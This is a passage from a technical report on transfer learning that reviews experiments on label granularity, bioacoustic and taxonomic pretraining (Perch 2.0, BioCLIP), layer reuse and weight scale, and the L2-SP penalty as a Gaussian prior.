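| No ImageNet-21k pretraining | – | 77.91% |

Changing only the labels shifted accuracy by almost ten points. With 519 categories, pretraining on about ten times as many images was no better than training on ImageNet alone. However, ImageNet-21k includes nearly all of the target's categories, and using labels from higher in the tree merges them. Part of the decline may therefore come from losing labels that the target needs. That part would be closer to the recall discussed in the previous section than to learning better features.

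Their second experiment used a fine-grained source. They pretrained ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the reduced iNaturalist 2021 training set, with labels from different levels of the biological hierarchy, then fine-tuned it on the same photographs with only 11 broad labels. They also trained the comparison network twice, both times on the 11 labels, so the extra training cannot explain any difference between the two networks.

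With more than about a hundred categories, the biological labels gave lower error than any of the alternatives. The error rose again when the labels became too fine, and it was very high when every photograph had its own label. A network can tell single photographs apart only by incidental details, which have little to do with whether the picture shows a bird or an insect.

How the labels divided the images also mattered. Random categories did worst. Hong and colleagues made other categories automatically by grouping photographs with similar CLIP features. Grouping within each of the 11 broad classes worked much better than grouping across the whole dataset, which let one category mix photographs from different classes. Having many labels therefore helps only if they follow distinctions that matter for the target task.

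### When finer labels do not help

Pirovano and colleagues looked for conditions under which fine labels do harm. From each of several standard datasets of small images, they took eight or nine categories and combined them into two broad classes. They trained one network on the two classes and another on the original categories. To get a broad prediction from the second network, they added up its probabilities within each class. On K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels gave higher accuracy when training images were scarce and lower accuracy when they were plentiful. Larger networks also gained more from fine labels than smaller ones did. A network with only ten hidden units, as in this test, has little capacity for distinctions that aren't needed to tell the two broad classes apart.

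Whether fine labels helped also depended on what the researchers call boundary redundancy. The boundary a network learns between cats and dogs is redundant if the task is to tell animals from vehicles, but necessary if one class combines cats with trucks and the other combines dogs with cars. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, fine labels never helped in the first case and consistently helped in the second.

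Pirovano and colleagues controlled redundancy exactly by using artificial points on eight concentric circles, with the two broad classes alternating from one circle to the next. When each circle was its own fine category, training on fine labels never gave worse results than training on coarse ones, and it gave better results when there were few points. The benefit shrank as the researchers mixed the categories across circles. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also gained more from fine labels when redundancy was low. In the largest network, AlexNet, the effect of having more weights per image partly reversed, and the researchers did not explain why.

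By this reasoning, species labels should help least with telling birds from mammals, because members of each group look alike. They should help more when the groups don't follow appearance, as with edible and poisonous mushrooms. Pirovano and colleagues cite earlier work on photographs of skin lesions, in which training on specific diseases was crucial for matching dermatologists at telling benign cases from malignant ones.

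Their result seems to conflict with the iNaturalist experiment, where fine labels helped with 11 broad biological groups. But the iNaturalist network was far larger and had a second round of training on the broad labels. Pirovano and colleagues measured only accuracy on the broad question, with new images of the same kind. Even if fine labels don't make a network more accurate on "bird or mammal", it may still have learned features of beaks that could help after transfer to CUB.

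### From birdsong to whale calls

In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) measured transfer directly, using animal sounds. The paper describes the second version of Perch, a network from Google DeepMind and Google Research that identifies species from their calls. Perch turns five seconds of audio into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and pitch on the other, which a convolutional network processes much like a photograph. The researchers trained networks on recordings from Xeno-Canto, a birdsong website, with labels of different granularity. They then froze each network and tested its features by linear probing on BEANS, a set of tasks that includes the sounds of bats, dogs and mosquitoes.

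Average accuracy was 83.7% with 10,906 categories, 82.0% with 2,398, 76.1% with 249 and 60.8% with 41. The last three category counts are close to the numbers of bird genera, families and orders. Labelling down to genus gave most of the benefit, and going from genus to species added only 1.7 points. Because the recordings were the same each time and many of the tasks did not involve birds, this is better evidence than the ImageNet-21k table that fine labels produce more useful features.

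The full Perch 2.0 model was trained on 1.54 million recordings, 89% of them of birds, with labels for 14,597 species and 198 other kinds of sound. It also had to identify which recording a five-second clip came from, a task with over 1.5 million categories. This resembles the one-label-per-photograph case that failed on iNaturalist, but Perch 2.0 also trained on species labels. Two clips from one recording may also not overlap, so the network has to find something they share. An automatic search for the best settings gave the recording task a small weight in the first phase of training and none in the last.

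Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, tested the frozen Perch 2.0 model on underwater recordings. The model had trained on between a dozen and a few dozen recordings of whales and their relatives, mostly made with phones above the water. The table shows results on a dataset of killer whale and humpback sounds, with 16 labelled examples per category. Each score is the chance that a recording from a category ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

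| Model | Training sounds | Species or noise | Killer whale or humpback | Killer whale populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google whale model | Whales | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.821 |
| BirdNET 2.3 | Birds and frogs | 0.959 | 0.991 | 0.933 |
| Perch 1.0 | Birds | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.931 |
| Perch 2.0 | Land animals, mostly birds | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.945 |

Models trained mostly on birds did better than a model specialized for whales, even at telling apart populations of a single whale species. Perch 2.0's scores are slightly inflated because its developers chose the final model partly by its results on these marine datasets. Perch 1.0 doesn't have this problem, since it was trained only on birds and is older than the killer whale dataset. The whale model is much smaller than the others, so its lower scores don't prove that whale recordings are worse for pretraining.

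The head can greatly affect performance. On killer whales and humpbacks, the whale model scored only 0.612 with its original head, against 0.954 with a new head on the same features. Burns and colleagues suggest that the original head had overfit to a particular microphone or some other detail of its training recordings.

Burns and colleagues offer three reasons why birdsong models transfer so well. The models are large and were trained on a lot of data, bird species are hard to tell apart and so require detailed features, and birds and marine mammals produce sound by a similar physical mechanism. The experiment with coarser labels supports the second reason, but nobody has separated the effects of the three on whale recordings.

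A model pretrained on data that resembles the target task can outperform a more broadly trained one, even when the broader model learned from fine-grained labels. *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) describes PULSE, a specialist model for grasshoppers, crickets and their relatives. It reports that PULSE was more accurate than the more broadly trained Perch 2.0 on field recordings from a new environment, both with and without local labels.

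### Training on full species names

An ordinary classification head does not record that two of its species are crows, but their biological names do. *BioCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this information to train a network on TreeOfLife-10M, a collection of 10.4 million images with 454,103 distinct labels. The images come from iNaturalist 2021, the Encyclopedia of Life and a set of laboratory photographs of insects.

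For each image they joined the seven ranks of the biological classification, from kingdom to species, into one string. The black-billed magpie becomes "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia". During training they varied the text, sometimes using only the last two words or the common name, so that the model would also work with shorter names.

BioCLIP starts from the weights of CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, and keeps its two-part design. An image encoder turns a photograph into a vector $z$, and a text encoder turns each name $k$ into a vector $c_k$. The probability of the correct name $s$ is

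$$p_s=\frac{\exp(z\cdot c_s/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot c_k/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the names in the current batch of images, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the probabilities more decisive. This is the softmax from an ordinary classifier, except that the text encoder computes each category's row of weights from its name. The model can therefore score a species it has never seen, as long as someone supplies the name.

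The text encoder processes a name from left to right, so its representation of each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Its representation of "Corvidae", the crow family, reflects the kingdom, phylum, class and order but not the genus or species. The names of two species in the family are identical up to that point, so their final vectors tend to be similar. Training the image encoder to match these vectors encourages it to give crows and magpies similar features too. This similarity isn't guaranteed, because training also adjusts the text encoder and can move two related names apart.

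To test whether full taxonomic names help, Stevens and colleagues trained smaller versions on a million images and tested them on 400 threatened species left out of the training data. Accuracy was 22.3% with genus and species alone and 26.6% with all seven ranks. The full names also give the model more information during the test, so better image features may account for only part of the gain.

The BioCLIP paper compared CLIP-style training with an ordinary classifier and a hierarchical classifier, which predicts every rank from kingdom to species. With one labelled example per category, average accuracy over ten tasks was 44.7% for CLIP-style training, 16.5% for the ordinary classifier and 19.3% for the hierarchical one. The hierarchical classifier's labels contained the whole taxonomic tree, so the tree alone cannot explain BioCLIP's accuracy. BioCLIP's text encoder also brings knowledge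 of names from its earlier training on captions, which a new classification head lacks.

The variety of labels mattered more than the number of images. A model trained on a million images from TreeOfLife-10M reached 30.9% on the removed species, compared with 21.3% for one trained on all 2.7 million images of iNaturalist 2021.

### What BioCLIP 2 learned beyond its labels

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, repeated the method on a larger scale. Their dataset, TreeOfLife-200M, has 214 million images with 952,257 different labels, including museum specimens and pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Their larger image encoder started from the weights of a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned web images. To preserve its general knowledge, they mixed 26 million of those captioned images into the training data.

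Given only the category names, BioCLIP 2 averaged 55.6% accuracy over ten tasks, compared with 37.6% for BioCLIP and 25.5% for the CLIP model that BioCLIP 2 started from. With five labelled examples per category on NABirds, BioCLIP 2 reached 92.4% and DINOv2 73.7%. The researchers removed exact and near copies of test images from the training data, TreeOfLife-200M, but it probably has other photographs of most NABirds species, so BioCLIP 2's NABirds score also mixes transfer with recall.

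They also tested the frozen features on tasks other than identifying species. FishNet has nine yes-or-no questions about each fish's habitat and ecological role, such as whether it can live in fresh water, and a prediction counts as correct only if all nine answers are right. BioCLIP 2 scored 39.8% and its starting model 27.9%. In plots of the features, freshwater fish separated more clearly from the others as the training set grew from one million to 214 million images.

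Gu and colleagues attribute this match with ecology to the taxonomic names. Related species often live in similar ways, so grouping relatives also groups species with similar habitats. Their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. When they trained on TreeOfLife-10M with just the genus and species, the FishNet score fell by only 1.3 points, although the genus still indicates which species are related. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored 37.4%. Much of the information about habitat must therefore be available from the fish's appearance.

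The paper plots BioCLIP 2's features for Darwin's finches in two dimensions, and the species line up roughly by beak size, from the small-beaked warbler finches to the large-beaked ground finches. In the starting model's plot, warbler finches and tree finches overlap. The labels don't include beak size, but they do include genus. Warbler finches belong to *Certhidea*, most tree finches to *Camarhynchus* and ground finches to *Geospiza*, so the birds are already labeled in groups that differ in beak size.

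The plots are also weak evidence because they use t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep close neighbours together. The method does not reliably preserve distances between groups, so the order of the finches across the page could be partly an artefact. A better test would be to measure beaks within a single genus and compare the measurements with distances in the original feature space.

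### Why differences within a species survive

A species name contains no information about a bird's sex or age, so a perfect species classifier could give every painted bunting the same features, whether it is a green female or a brightly coloured male. Ordinary classifiers tend towards this after long training, an effect known as neural collapse.

BioCLIP 2 did not collapse in this way. Gu and colleagues trained a species classifier on its features of juveniles and tested it on adults, then trained another classifier to tell juveniles from adults. They did the same for males and females. With more training data, BioCLIP 2 became better both at recognising a species across its different forms and at telling those forms apart.

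Their explanation is geometric. Write the features of an image as $z=c_s+\delta$, where $c_s$ is the vector for the correct species name and $\delta$ is the individual's difference from it. The score for any name $k$ is then

$$z\cdot c_k=c_s\cdot c_k+\delta\cdot c_k.$$

If $\delta$ is at right angles to every name vector, the last term is zero and the difference has no effect on the scores. For example, let two species have the name vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. A male and a female of the first species, at $(1,0,0.3)$ and $(1,0,-0.3)$, both score 1 for their own species and 0 for the other, so the training objective does not favor bringing them together.

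The paper's theorem covers small differences that are not exactly at right angles to the name vectors. If the species are already well separated, the extra loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\left[\sum_k w_k(\delta\cdot c_k)^2-(\delta\cdot c_s)^2\right],$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that the model gives to name $k$ for an image located exactly at $c_s$. Differences are costly mainly when they point towards a species that the model might confuse with the right one.

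This shows that training can preserve sex and age differences, but not that it must produce them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the growing separation but did not prove it. The geometry is also less simple than in the example. With 768 feature dimensions and 952,257 labels, there may be no direction at right angles to all the name vectors. The theorem also assumes that these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, whereas the explanation for the ecological groups relies on related species having similar vectors. The result is best treated as an approximation for the few species a model is likely to confuse.

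The measurements mostly support this. Gu and colleagues found that as the training set grew, a smaller share of the difference between juveniles and adults lay along the directions that separate the species. The distance between the juvenile and adult averages also shrank, but the scatter around each average shrank more, so the two groups became easier to separate.

Captions are another possible source of this structure, since people who post bird photographs sometimes write "male" or "juvenile". The starting model had learned from captions, and BioCLIP 2 continued to train on some. In a smaller run, however, leaving out the added captions changed the score by less than half a point on NeWT, the set of wildlife tasks from the 2021 iNaturalist paper. In the starting model's plots, males and females overlapped heavily. Most of the separation therefore seems to have come from training on the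 organism photographs, though the weights may have started with some sensitivity to sex and age.

### Reading the tree of life back from the features

Stevens and colleagues plotted BioCLIP's features for iNaturalist photographs that it had not trained on, and the orders of insects and the families of butterflies and moths formed separate clusters. They concluded that the model had learned a hierarchy that matches the tree of life. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the network discovered evolutionary relationships. That argument has three premises:

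1. Photographs of related species have similar features.
2. This arrangement would be very unlikely by chance.
3. The best explanation is that the network worked out the relationships from the photographs.

The plots support the claim that related organisms have similar features, and chance is an implausible explanation. But they barely support the claim that the network worked out the relationships for itself. BioCLIP's training labels stated the kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus of most organisms, so the same clusters would be about equally likely if the network had just learned its labels.

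The validation images were new to BioCLIP, but their species and families were not. The plots therefore show that the model can apply a classification it had already learned to new pictures. The 400 removed species are a harder test, because the model had no labels showing where they belonged. Even there, recognising an unfamiliar magpie as a member of *Pica* means placing it in a group that biologists had already defined.

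A network could group related species correctly without any taxonomic labels, because relatives inherit similar bodies. The original CLIP model provides some evidence for this. It had no systematic training in taxonomy, but it also separated the main animal phyla in the same plots. Its features were much less orderly for insect orders and for butterfly and moth families, where BioCLIP's labels evidently made a difference.

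The reply shows that the labels need not be responsible for all of the agreement, but it also provides an explanation that doesn't involve discovering ancestry. A network that grouped animals purely by appearance would match the tree of life wherever relatives look alike. Cases where appearance and ancestry suggest different groupings are therefore the informative ones. Swifts, for example, look like swallows but are more closely related to hummingbirds. If BioCLIP separates swifts from swallows, it may only have learned to do so from their names, which put them in different orders. If a network trained without names or captions placed swifts closer to hummingbirds than to swallows, that would suggest it had found less obvious signs of ancestry in the photographs.

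Another test could use the order in which species within a genus split off, which the seven ranks don't record. An experimenter could compare distances between those species' features with a family tree based on DNA. They would have to account for overall visual similarity, for instance by checking whether a simpler measure of colour and shape predicts the tree equally well.

A third experiment would assign genera to families at random and retrain the model on the false names. If the crows' features moved towards those of the unrelated birds in their new family, the names would be responsible for the grouping. If they stayed close to those of the jays, appearance alone would be enough to explain it.

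## Reused features and other benefits of pretrained weights

A network that starts from pretrained weights usually ends up more accurate than one trained from scratch, and it gets there in fewer steps. Reusable features and well-scaled weights may explain this. The network may also learn faster, and so finish ahead when training time is limited, or its weights may lie in a region from which training tends to reach similar, good solutions. All four explanations can be true at once. Most experiments in this section used weights pretrained on ImageNet, and none used weights pretrained on iNaturalist or another fine-grained dataset.

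### Copying layers one at a time

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how useful each layer is for a new task. They split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new, randomly initialized layers above them on B. If the copied layers worked as well for B as for A, the new network should match the original B network's accuracy of 62.5%.

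Yosinski and colleagues copied the early layers of a network trained on task A, froze them, and trained new layers above them on task B. With one or two copied layers, which mostly detect edges and patches of colour, the new network matched the accuracy of a network trained only on B. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven, partly because later features are more specific to A. A control experiment showed a second cause. When the researchers copied three to six layers from the network trained on B, froze them, and retrained the layers above on B, accuracy still fell, even though the copied features suited the task. The researchers concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other when they train together, and that new upper layers cannot always relearn the match. This problem was worst at layers four and five. At layers six and seven, most of the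 loss came from features that were specific to A.

Features also transferred less well between less similar tasks. When one half contained only man-made things and the other only natural things, freezing seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Features from the dissimilar half still worked better than random untrained filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance once they filled three or more layers.

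When the copied layers kept training, however, networks that started from A's layers were 1.6 points more accurate on average than the original B network, and 2.1 points more accurate when they inherited at least five layers. Longer training doesn't explain this, because networks that started from B's own layers trained for just as long and were 1.4 points less accurate than those that started from A's. The size of the weights is also an unlikely explanation, since B's trained weights should have been just as well scaled. The networks that started from A's layers had the benefit of training on an extra 645,000 images, and some of that benefit remained after 450,000 steps of further training.

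### Keeping the scale and destroying the features

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the scale of the weights directly. For each layer of an ImageNet network, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. This keeps the scale but destroys every feature. On chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, networks with these weights learned faster than networks with ordinary random weights.

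The effect on the final score depended on the amount of training data. The retina score is the chance that the network ranks an eye that needs a specialist above one that does not. With 10,000 training images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from random weights with the ImageNet scale, and 94.8% from the full ImageNet weights, so scale alone gave most of the gain. With 100,000 images, all three scores were between 95.8% and 96.0%, so the choice of starting weights made almost no difference.

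*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) reports the same comparison on five medical datasets. The table gives the ResNet-50 results. The datasets use different scoring measures, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Target | Images | Ordinary random weights | ImageNet scale only | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
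| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Tissue slides | 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The full weights helped greatly on the skin photographs, which were the most similar to ImageNet by the researchers' measure, but the scale alone did not help. On the tissue slides, which were the least similar, the gain was small, and nearly all of it came from the scale. A vision transformer of about the same size depended much more on the full weights. On skin lesions, it scored 0.607 with the scale alone and 0.824 with the full weights. *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) also found that the full weights clearly beat the scale alone when data were scarce.

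Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu and colleagues had found an isolated case, in which the dataset is large and looks very different from ImageNet. Most of the results fit this conclusion. The exception is the result with 10,000 retina images, a small dataset on which scale still accounted for most of the gain.

More recent work shows that pretraining can also speed up later training without any shared visual features. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise, and then trained it again on the same photographs with new random labels. After a warm-up of about five passes through the data, each further pass on the first labels saved about one pass on the second. Training first on images of random coloured pixels also helped, and for a while each pass saved more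 than one pass on the photographs.

To find which weights produced the benefit, Yu and Guth kept one type of trained weight and reset the rest. The last layer's weights had grown about 24-fold, and shrinking them to their original size removed their benefit. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and shrinking them made almost no difference, so their benefit must come from how the weights are arranged. In ordinary transfer, the engineer discards the old last layer and loses its benefit. The convolutional benefit could remain, but the study measured only how fast a small network memorises its training images, not its accuracy on new ones.

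### Shuffling the images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four target datasets that look progressively less like ImageNet: photographs of objects, clipart, chest X-rays, and quick line drawings from an online game. They limited each target to 50,000 training images and also trained networks from scratch on the same images.

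Pretraining raised accuracy on all four targets. The gain was largest on the photographs, as feature reuse predicts. On clipart, accuracy was 74.3% with pretraining and 57.9% without. But pretraining also helped with X-rays and line drawings, and it sped up training on every target.

The researchers then cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks can still contain a wheel or an ear, but smaller ones contain only bits of texture, and one-pixel blocks preserve only the image's set of colours. In the most extreme version, they shuffled the red, green and blue values separately.

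All the networks became less accurate as the blocks shrank. The relative advantage of pretraining also shrank on photographs and clipart, so much of that advantage must have depended on recognisable visual structure. It did not shrink on line drawings, which means that something other than visual features was helping. Pretrained networks also learned at a fairly steady rate at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically as the blocks shrank. Features such as edges and wheels cannot explain the pretrained networks' faster start on images that no longer contain those features.

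Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the benefit that remains after shuffling the images to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. Their test can't rule out that the benefit comes from well-scaled weights instead, because shuffling doesn't change the pretrained weights. Yu and Guth's result with random pixels shows that training can speed up even when the two sets of images have different pixel statistics.

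In another experiment, the researchers separated speed from accuracy more clearly by fine-tuning copies of the ImageNet network saved at different points in pretraining. Copies from around the tenth pass through ImageNet already gave most of the increase in speed. Accuracy on photographs and clipart kept improving with later copies, up to about the sixtieth pass. If faster learning were the only benefit, speed and accuracy should have levelled off together.

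### Similar solutions from the same start

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared finished networks with one another, and the table shows their results on clipart. Feature similarity is measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares two layers by which images have similar representations in each. It is 1 if the layers arrange the images identically and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the two networks' weights.

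| Pair of networks | Mistakes both made | Mistakes only one made | First-layer similarity | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained | 3,165 | 1,203 | 0.433 | 178 |
| Both from scratch | 5,359 | 1,631 | 0.003 | 822 |
| One of each | 3,263 | 3,461 | 0.015 | not reported |

The shared mistakes are weak evidence that pretrained networks resemble each other, though the paper treats them as a sign of it. A pretrained network shared about 84% of its mistakes with another pretrained network, but the figure was about 87% for two networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network and one trained from scratch disagreed more, mainly because one was much less accurate than the other.

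The differences in features and weights are much larger. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the pretrained pair started with identical backbones and the other pair with different random weights. The near-zero similarities are still surprising, because Matsoukas and colleagues used the same measure on medical images and found that convolutional networks seemed to learn similar features from different starting weights, except in their final layers.

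The test for loss barriers is more convincing because it included a control for the shared start. Let $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$ be the weights of two finished networks. The researchers built a series of networks between them,

$$\Theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\Theta+\lambda\,\tilde\Theta,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

and tested each one without further training. At $\lambda=0.5$, every weight is the average of the two originals. Averaging usually ruins a network, because two networks can solve the same task with their units arranged in incompatible ways. The accuracy then drops between the two ends, and this drop is the barrier.

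There was generally no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, and some of the averaged networks were slightly better than either original. There was no barrier even between networks fine-tuned on different targets, such as photographs and clipart. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, which was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights.

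ImageNet weights therefore lead training to a shared region of solutions. The experiment doesn't show that being in this region makes the networks accurate, since reused features could be responsible for both the accuracy and the shared region.

### Why cars and aircraft gained so little

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) found that ImageNet weights hardly improved final accuracy on two small fine-grained datasets, even though reusable features should matter most when the target dataset is small. They compared 16 networks on 12 datasets and searched for good training settings for each. The full results, in the paper's 2018 preprint, show how much the gain varied. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the frozen features come from Inception v4.

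| Target | Training images | Frozen ImageNet features | Inception v4, from scratch | Inception v4, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 64.2 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 91.7 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 59.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| Birdsnap | 47,386 | 61.4 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 93.4 | 81.2 | 93.7 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
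| Flowers-102 | 2,040 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.5 | 87.9 | 97.5 |

The well-known finding that ImageNet pretraining has minimal benefit refers to Inception v4, the best network on cars and aircraft, while ResNet-50 gained seven points on aircraft from pretraining. Three other networks did slightly worse on aircraft with ImageNet weights than without them. These were the only cases of negative transfer among the 192 combinations of network and dataset.

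Kornblith and colleagues attribute the small gains to ImageNet's categories. ImageNet has more car photographs than Stanford Cars, but it divides them into only 10 broad types, whereas it has 59 kinds of bird and most of the breeds in Oxford Pets. The accuracy of linear probes on the frozen features fits this explanation. They were almost as accurate as fine-tuning for pets, but about 29 points less accurate than fine-tuning for cars and aircraft. The pretrained features already captured most of what the network needed to tell pet breeds apart, but it had to learn much more from the target images to distinguish car models.

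Flowers fit this pattern less well, because ImageNet covers them poorly and yet pretraining added between four and ten points for these two networks. Flowers-102 is the smallest of the 12 datasets, and having only 20 images per category limits what a network can learn. But size can't be the whole explanation either, because Inception v4 did as well on aircraft from scratch as with fine-tuning when it had only 16 images per category.

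These results are consistent with the large gains on birds reported earlier. Cui and colleagues' 6.4-point gain on CUB came from replacing ImageNet weights with iNaturalist weights, whereas Kornblith and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with no pretraining. Both sources also contain closer matches for birds than for car models. A source with thousands of car models might well improve accuracy on Stanford Cars, but this study did not include one.

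Pretraining made training much faster, even where it barely changed the final accuracy. On average across the datasets, Inception v4 came close to its best result after 26 passes through the training images when fine-tuned, compared with 444 when trained from scratch. For cars and aircraft, this faster training was the main benefit.

### High accuracy without useful reuse

High accuracy on a new task does not show that the source network learned the right features for it. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pretrained models*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) built images from two digits side by side. They trained a source network to name the left digit, then froze it and trained a new head to name the right one. A setting $\beta$ controlled how often the digits matched. At $\beta=1$ they always matched, and at $\beta=0$ the left digit gave no information about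 the right one.

Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with $\beta$. But even at $\beta=0$ it was well above the 10% expected from guessing, although the source task had never rewarded the network for reading the right digit. Random initial weights pass some information about the whole image to the last layer, and training doesn't erase all of it. In one version, the researchers set the weights from the right half of the image to zero at the start. Training still moved them slightly, enough for a new head to reach about 49% on pairs of handwritten digits. To show that the source task taught the network anything useful, a linear probe should therefore beat both chance and a probe on an untrained network of the same design.

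The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on real photographs to distinguish dogs from cats, with about 94% accuracy, and applied it unchanged to other pairs of categories. It separated camels from beds and cattle from beds very well, with its "dog" output standing for the animal and "cat" for the bed. On coffee and coins, and on coffee and bread, it did slightly worse than guessing until they trained a new head.

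Mohamud and Brink suggest that the network was relying on the scene, since people tend to photograph dogs, camels and cattle outdoors, and cats and beds indoors, but they did not test this. Camels may also look more like dogs than beds do, and many photographs of cats may include a bed. Pasting the camels into bedrooms and the beds into fields would help separate these explanations. If the accuracy fell sharply, the network would have been reusing a background feature, which helps on this dataset but is not a property of camels themselves.

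### When a feature counts as transferred

In this report, a feature was transferred if it meets two conditions:

1. The source network already had the feature before fine-tuning, and it responds to the target's images.
2. Removing the feature makes the network worse at the target task.

The definition applies to one named feature at a time. In the dog-and-cat experiment, a feature for outdoor scenes may have been transferred even though no feature for camels was.

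A network can score well on its source task without having the features a new task needs. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared pairs of networks whose source-task scores differed by an average of only 0.0036. One network in each pair had also been trained to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need, and it scored an average of 0.172 higher on those tasks when labels were scarce. An experimenter therefore has to look for the feature itself in the source network, for example by checking whether a direction in its activations responds to aircraft windows and not to other rows of small dark shapes.

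A layer may change little during fine-tuning because the task hardly depends on it, so similarity before and after fine-tuning is not enough to establish the second condition. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of large networks changed little during training even when they began with random weights, which contained no learned features to reuse. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) uses this similarity to measure feature reuse, comparing each layer of a medical imaging network before and after training on the target.

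To remove a feature, let $h$ be a layer's activations for one image, $\mu$ their average over the target images, and $u$ the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h-\big[u\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,u.$$

Every image then has the same average value along $u$, so the later layers cannot use that direction to tell images apart. Any change to a network's activations may reduce accuracy, so the loss should be larger than the loss from removing other directions along which the activations vary equally.

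Removing a feature after fine-tuning tests whether the finished network uses it, while removing it from the source weights before fine-tuning tests whether the network needed to inherit it. If the network relearns the feature from the target images and becomes just as accurate, inheriting it saved training time at most.

Sharma found window features in a network after fine-tuning it on aircraft. If the original ImageNet network already had these features, checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would show whether they persisted or disappeared and formed again. Removing a window feature might have no effect even if the network uses windows, because another direction might carry the same information. The experimenter would then have to remove both.

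## Pretrained weights as a prior over new solutions

A ResNet-50 has about 4,000 times as many weights as CUB has training images, so a vast number of weight settings label every training image correctly. These settings may rely on different features and do better or worse on new photographs. Which one training reaches depends partly on the starting weights.

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its only training example has $x_1=x_2=1$ and a correct answer of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the example perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights by the same amount here because the two inputs are equal. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), the perfect solution closest to that start. If the 0.8 came from an earlier task, the model still relies mostly on the first input, even though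 relying on both equally would fit the new example just as well.

Researchers call such a preference among equally good fits an inductive bias. It works much like a prior in Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution over possible answers before any data are observed.

### The L2-SP penalty

An engineer can also impose the preference directly. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed a penalty called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It adds two terms to $L$, the average loss on the target images, so fine-tuning minimises

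$$L(\theta,W)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_S\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the squared distance between the backbone's weights $\theta$ and their pretrained values $\theta_S$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The new head $W$ has no pretrained values, so its penalty pulls it towards zero. Weight decay, the usual penalty in fine-tuning, pulls the backbone towards zero as well, and so away from its pretrained values.

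L2-SP is the same thing as a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. Suppose that, before seeing the target images, each backbone weight has a bell-shaped distribution around its pretrained value with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log p(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta-\theta_S\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after seeing $n$ images are those that minimise $nL$ plus this quantity. Dividing by $n$ gives the L2-SP penalty with $\alpha=1/(n\sigma^2)$. A large $\alpha$ corresponds to a narrow prior, and a fixed prior has less influence as the number of images grows. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

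The effect on a single weight is a compromise. Suppose the target loss alone would put the weight at $w^*$, and the loss rises around that point like a parabola with curvature $h$. The minimum with the penalty is then at

$$w=\frac{h}{h+\alpha}\,w^*+\frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}\,w_S,$$

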